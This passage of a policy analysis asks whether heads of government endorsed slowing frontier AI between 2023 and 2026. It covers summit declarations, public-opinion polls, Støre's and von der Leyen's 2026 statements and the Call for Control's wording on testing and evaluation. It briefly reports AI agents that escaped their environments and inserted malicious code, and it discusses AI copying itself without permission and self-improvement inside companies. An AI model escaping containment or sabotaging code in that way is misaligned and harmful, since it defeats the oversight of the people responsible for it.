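A host who wants many signatures also has a reason to keep the text vague. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China did not sign at Seoul but did sign in Paris, and the even vaguer Delhi declaration of 2026 attracted more countries still. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) recommends keeping advanced AI as the core theme, or at least a core track, and considers steering committees and multi-year agendas. Such measures would make sense only if a host-led series tended to drift from its theme.

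The summit hosts' influence cannot explain policy at home, because no organiser made Trump revoke an order or the Commission withdraw its liability directive.

### Did leaders follow voters?

Americans became more concerned about AI as leaders warned of its risks, and remained concerned after leaders retreated from those warnings. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In June 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had spoken in Paris, it was 50%, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a separate 2024 Pew survey, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far.

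British opinion moved away from the government's position. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. In the winter of 2022 to 2023, 62% chose laws and regulation. Two years later, as Starmer prepared to launch his growth plan, 72% did.

European answers were more mixed. In a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission ordered in 2024 and published in February 2025, 62% of respondents viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84% said workplace AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Those results could support both of von der Leyen's messages. The Ipsos figures for France and Germany also point towards optimism, but they start in 2022, before most people had used ChatGPT, so they don't show when the change happened.

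None of these questions was about extinction, and people who express concern in a survey may not change their vote because of it. If voters care more about prices and hospitals, a leader is free to do almost anything on AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that public unease may have outpaced party positions, but they warn that the surveys and speeches come from different countries and periods. On this evidence, the public was still worried about AI when leaders turned to opportunity in 2025, so a loss of public concern does not explain the change.

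### The test of autumn 2026

Causes are easy to fit to a change that has already happened. The return of the warnings in September 2026 is a harder test, because each explanation should also account for a change in the opposite direction.

| Explanation | What it would have predicted for autumn 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | New warnings only from new leaders | Burnham was new, but von der Leyen, Macron and Støre were not |
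| Rivalry | Little talk of danger while the race continued | Correct for Trump, wrong for about 30 other governments |
| Growth and investment | Little talk of danger while economies needed investment | Wrong for von der Leyen and Burnham, who wanted growth and warned anyway |
| Company lobbying | Leaders repeat what the main companies want | Partly correct: company heads asked for a slower pace and some leaders echoed them |
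| No visible disaster | Warnings return after a serious incident | Correct |
| Summit hosts | The same host produces the same kind of text | Wrong: Macron hosted two very different declarations |

The economic pressures had not eased by 2026. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, in which she called for pacing, von der Leyen (2026) also said that "kickstarting Europe's economy is our number one priority". She put the trade deficit with China at €1 billion a day and said it had reached "a tipping point". If growth and rivalry alone had stopped leaders from issuing warnings in 2025, they should have done so again in 2026.

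The incidents fit the evidence much better. Von der Leyen cited AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and the signatories of the Call for Control referred to the same summer's events. But OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the leaders' main warnings came only after Amodei's appeal of 11 September. By 14 September, two days before von der Leyen spoke, the Associated Press was reporting that industry warnings had revived the debate (*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, ABC News, 2026).

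Von der Leyen openly followed the heads of AI companies. She told Parliament that they thought it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring the leading laboratories together and discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts" to pace frontier models. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised to work on safety with Canada and Britain.

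This resembles what happened in 2023, when António Guterres cited AI's developers 13 days after the extinction statement. In both years, politicians who could not judge the danger themselves relied on people who seemed able to. But the dates could mislead, because von der Leyen gives her annual address every September and the UN General Assembly meets that month, so leaders were about to speak anyway. Work on a text with 22 signatories also probably began before Amodei's appeal.

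Burnham relied on company heads and on the AI Security Institute, which Sunak had only just created in 2023. The institute's letter briefed him on the growing risks, so he had advice from the government's own experts when he told MPs that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer". *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* (Gill and Shepley, 2023), by two researchers at the Institute for Government, a London think tank, anticipated this situation. It advised Britain to be cautious about limiting AI development at home, but allowed a possible exception if existential threats "came closer to materialising". Much of Burnham's change of tone could therefore be a response to new information about the technology, which none of the six explanations quite covers.

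Trump heard from the same company heads and could read about the same attack. In September he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The American counterpart of Britain's institute was receiving about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. Incidents and insiders' warnings can explain why the alarm came that autumn, but whether a country's leader joined in still depended on who held the office.

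## Whether any head of government endorsed slowing AI

No sitting head of government is known to have clearly and publicly endorsed slower AI development between March 2023 and early December 2026. Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, came closest. In September 2026 he said the most advanced models had to develop at a pace that let people keep control of them. But he did not say the current pace was too fast, and he proposed no pause, cap or agreed limit. Ursula von der Leyen went further that month, but she does not lead a national government.

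### How governments answered the pause letter

No government imposed the moratorium the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for, and the first replies from people in power were mostly about safety rules.

Joe Biden's response mattered most because most of the companies able to train a system more powerful than GPT-4 were American. On 4 April 2023, thirteen days after the date on the letter, he told his science advisers that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them, though no law then required this. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, Biden said that it remained to be seen, but that it could be.

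In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government published its "pro-innovation" policy paper on 29 March, as the letter was making news. Officials had written the paper before the letter appeared, and the letter did not change the government's course. By October Sunak was explaining why Britain would not rush to regulate.

Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied to the pause letter with their own open letter in April 2023. They shared its concern about how fast AI was moving but found some of its language alarmist. They asked von der Leyen and Biden to call a world summit on AI, and Sunak held one that November.

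On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The letter's signatories wanted to pause the training of more powerful models, but the order restricted an existing product on privacy grounds and left OpenAI free to continue that training. The authority acted independently of Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, whose deputy, Matteo Salvini, criticised the order as excessive.

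In June 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called for pausing the EU's AI Act rather than AI development.

### Støre on the pace of development

Støre first commented on the company heads' warnings a few days after Dario Amodei's appeal for a slower pace. He found it thought-provoking that the heads of three of the biggest American AI companies were warning about their own businesses. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that if the leaders of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, "we would have stepped in". He was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response. Digi.no published the interview on 16 September as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

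The comparison with arms makers is a strong one, because a government that stepped in at a weapons factory whose managers had lost control would probably begin by stopping production. But Støre did not say what stepping in would mean for AI, and Norway has no frontier AI company. When an interviewer asked what an appeal could change, Støre's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, replied that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because the research frontier lay with a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

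When Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September, Støre first praised AI as a very useful technology that could strengthen the economy, advance science and make companies more competitive. He then said the most advanced models must develop "at such a pace that we still keep control" (translated from the Finnish text in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

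There is a reasonable case for counting Støre's statement as an endorsement. He made it ten days after the head of Anthropic had asked the whole industry to slow down, so his listeners knew the argument about pace. He had also taken seriously the warning that companies were losing control. If control is slipping, and development may only go as fast as control allows, then development should slow down. Bengio and colleagues' 2023 demand that governments be ready to halt dangerous work was also conditional, and it still counts as support for slowing.

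But Bengio and colleagues specified a halt and the event that should trigger it, while Støre specified neither. Governments could meet his standard with better testing and monitoring, the measures he asked for in the Call, while AI improved as fast as before. Støre is best described as accepting the principle that control should set the pace, without endorsing slowing.

His later actions fit that reading. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that his government was preparing a strategy for AI safety by 12 October, and its headline includes the comment that it is difficult to know how much to regulate a technology. In November Norway joined the Paris declaration and agreed a joint statement with Britain, which the Cabinet Office published. None of these steps limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

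Stubb's comment at the launch differs between translations. In the Norwegian version quoted by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, he said people could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was the best way forward. In the Finnish version, the third option is to withdraw, so only a Norwegian reader would conclude that Stubb had considered slowing AI and preferred something else. Cooperation and slowing also need not be alternatives, since Amodei wanted companies and governments to cooperate in order to slow down. Stubb is a head of state, so neither version could be an example of a head of government endorsing a slowdown. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that he also joined the November meeting on the Paris declaration by video.

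### Merz, Albanese and Macron

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, also signed the Call for Control. At his government's digital summit on 2 November, he said that AI was often developing faster than politicians could act, but that this was no reason for hurry at any price, according to the summary in Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz* (2026). He referred to the rhythm of human life. His party's account, Kerl's *Merz* (2026), describes his central message as being that AI must follow human values.

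Merz may have meant that AI companies should not hurry, or that lawmakers should not hurry to catch up with them. The second reading fits better, because he was answering the complaint that politicians were too slow. If he meant the first, the leader of Europe's largest economy was questioning the AI race itself. Even then, he was saying only that companies should not pursue speed regardless of the consequences, which falls short of asking them to slow down.

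Reporters can also make a leader sound more supportive of slowing AI than he was. After Donald Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN on 22 September, journalists in New York asked Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese about it. AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* reports that he denied Trump had dampened efforts by Australia and other nations to "slow the roll out". That phrase is the reporter's; Albanese said that the countries had "put forward a strong position" and that "we need to make sure that humans are in control". In any case, a slower rollout would delay people's use of AI but not necessarily slow the improvement of the newest models.

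Albanese told a UN meeting on protecting children that the risks of AI included biological weapons and "even the loss of control of AI systems themselves". Like Sunak in 2023, he was speaking for himself when he acknowledged loss of control, but he did not call it unlikely, as Sunak had. He then asked for safeguards.

At the same UN gathering, Emmanuel Macron said countries had to act at once and not repeat their mistakes with social networks, AAP News reported. He wanted to "understand how these models develop" and then find the proper answers. In Paris the year before, he had told investors "Let's rush." Now he wanted governments to move quickly too, but he did not ask companies to slow down. Andy Burnham took a similar position in November.

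### Waiting for rivals

Albanese also said in New York that he would "wait and see" what came out of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, planned for 24 September in Washington. This was realistic for a country with no frontier laboratory. Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, who thought that slowing frontier AI development "ought not to be too hard" because only about half a dozen companies would have to agree. If he was right about the number, the decision lay mostly with Washington and Beijing.

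In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese-controlled AI. His answer was more open than his speech in Paris three months earlier, in which he had rejected restrictions outright, but he did not promise to pause if China did. Vance is also not a head of government, and President Trump said nothing comparable.

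Biden and Xi had already agreed on one limit in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement restricts one use of AI but does not limit how capable AI becomes. According to Information Age, Reuters expected the 2026 meeting to cover similar topics: monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, self-policing, and sharing information between American and Chinese laboratories. Senator Bernie Sanders called the company heads' proposals "not enough" and urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence.

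A prime minister of a small country would have lost little directly by saying the same as Sanders. Norway and Australia have no leading AI company that a pause would hurt. But they depend on the United States for defence and for access to AI, and Trump had made his view of such proposals clear. That may be why their leaders stuck to safeguards, though none of them gave it as a reason.

### Former leaders, the Commission president, the UN and the pope

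Former heads of government were freer to endorse limits on AI. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, both signed. Most red lines of this kind forbid a specific use or behaviour, such as letting an AI system copy itself without permission, and do not restrict general progress. Støre and his co-signatories included no such prohibitions in the Call they published almost exactly a year later.

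The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released that October, was tougher. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. This meets the strict definition of slowing because it limits how capable AI may become. Its best-known signatory from politics was Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. She was never a head of government, since the Irish presidency is largely ceremonial and the prime minister, the Taoiseach, runs the government.

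The Elders, a group of former leaders that Santos chairs, also published a declaration on AI. Gro Harlem Brundtland, three times prime minister of Norway, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, signed it. They wrote that AI was "here to stay", and they wanted it to contribute to a safer and more prosperous future. They also urged governments to work together "to change its trajectory", which governments could do without slowing AI down.

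Among people still in office, von der Leyen made the clearest statement in favour of slowing when she called on Europe to "pace the frontier" on 16 September 2026, though the Commission planned only to support the industry's own efforts. Five days later she signed the Call for Control, which heads of government also agreed to. The text is weaker than her own statement and contains no request for a slower pace. The drafts are not public, so it is unclear whether the other leaders were unwilling to accept such a request or were never asked to.

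António Guterres also spoke more strongly than in 2023, when he had attributed the warning of existential risk to AI's developers. By September 2026 he was naming uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks facing humanity, along with the climate crisis and inequality, according to the President of the Republic of Finland. Calling AI a risk does not show that he wanted to slow its development.

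Although popes are sovereigns of Vatican City, they have addressed AI as religious leaders and treated it mainly as a moral question. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis asked for a binding international treaty on AI, but he did not ask for it to limit the pace of development. That June he told G7 leaders to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advised the Vatican on AI, signed the superintelligence statement, but his signature does not commit the pope.

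### Do safeguards slow AI anyway?

This section depends on a distinction between slowing AI and adding safeguards, which Sam Altman, one of the most important people in the industry, does not fully accept. In September 2026 he supported "pacing", which he said did not mean stopping. Progress would still be rapid, he wrote, but "slower than it otherwise could be", because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, 2026). A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. If Altman is right, leaders who asked for mandatory testing and outside evaluation were also asking for slower AI, even if they did not say so.

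The wording of the Call, as the President of the Republic of Finland published it, gives each side something to work with.

| Wording of the Call | How it could slow AI | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | A model that needs a test reaches customers later, and one that fails might never reach them | Models improve in the laboratory before anyone deploys them |
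| "independent evaluation" with "sufficient access" | Evaluators take up staff time and may find a reason to stop | Nothing in the text lets an evaluator stop anything |
| "enable verification" | Rivals cannot trust a shared limit unless someone can check it | The signatories set no limit to check |
| "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" | The states might agree on a limit when they meet | They would meet after the crossing, with no duty to agree |

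Testing models before release can delay them without slowing development. Suppose a company finishes a better model every eight weeks and then tests each one for four weeks. Every model reaches the public four weeks late, but a new one still arrives every eight weeks, and the tenth is just as capable as it would have been without testing. Development slows only if the tests hold up work on the next model. That could happen if there were too few evaluators, if the company needed money from one release to pay for the next, or if a model failed and engineers had to fix it. All three are plausible, and the size of the effect would depend on how strict the tests were, which the signatories did not specify.

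The gap matters most for self-improvement, the danger that alarmed Burnham and von der Leyen. A company can use an unreleased model to help design its successor. Tests before release would not cover that work unless "deployment" included use inside the company, and the Call does not define the word. Self-improvement could therefore speed up inside companies even if governments required tests of every public model.

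The argument about thresholds is better. To agree to slow down, states need to know how capable the models are and whether others are keeping to the deal. The letter's signatories had wanted their pause to be verifiable for the same reason. An institution that could measure capabilities, verify claims and call a meeting could do most of what a slowdown requires, and a leader who feared Washington would reject the word "slow" might sensibly start by building one. The signatories also welcomed "recently launched initiatives" to manage the risks of frontier technology, which could be a tactful reference to the proposals for pacing.

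OpenAI was more explicit about slowing AI than any of these governments. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", ABC News reports. The leaders did not adopt that language. In their text, they described "rapid development" as a risk only "if not appropriately managed" and proposed managing it.

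Some people want safeguards but oppose slowing AI. Karin Verspoor, the dean of computing at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that a slower pace could limit AI's good uses, and that people should concentrate on governance and responsible use instead. If her position counted as support for slowing, the term would no longer distinguish supporters from opponents. It would also have to cover copyright rules, planning laws and electricity prices, since they all delay AI companies, and nearly every head of government would then count as having unknowingly endorsed slowing AI.

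Biden's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are hard to classify even by their purpose. He clearly meant to hold back a rival's AI, but he wanted the American frontier to keep moving, so this was not slowing AI in the strict sense.

Campaigners who wanted a prohibition did not think the Call contained one. Two days after its launch, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote that governments should prohibit superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). On balance, the Call's signatories asked for measures that might delay some models and could make a future limit workable, but they did not ask for the limit itself.

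### How strong the negative finding is

The United Nations has 193 member states, and many of them changed leaders between 2023 and 2026. The statements reviewed here come mainly from English, Norwegian, Finnish and German sources, and are a small part of what several hundred prime ministers and presidents said in parliaments, interviews and local broadcasts. A single statement in another language, such as Amharic or Samoan, could overturn the finding. Stubb's remark shows that even in an official text, the word "slow" can appear in one language and be missing from the version in a neighbouring language.

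Private conversations are a bigger gap in the evidence. Støre's calls to other leaders in September and Burnham's talks with company heads were all private. A leader has good reason to raise a slowdown in private first, because a public proposal that the US and China rejected would achieve little and might annoy both.

The finding is much firmer for the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Journalists follow their statements about AI closely, and a call for a pause from any of them would have been front-page news after 11 September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace. The finding is weakest for small countries, where such a statement would have the fewest consequences for the leader and be easiest to miss. It is also more certain for actions than for statements, since a government that had imposed a moratorium on frontier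 AI would have had to tell the companies to stop.
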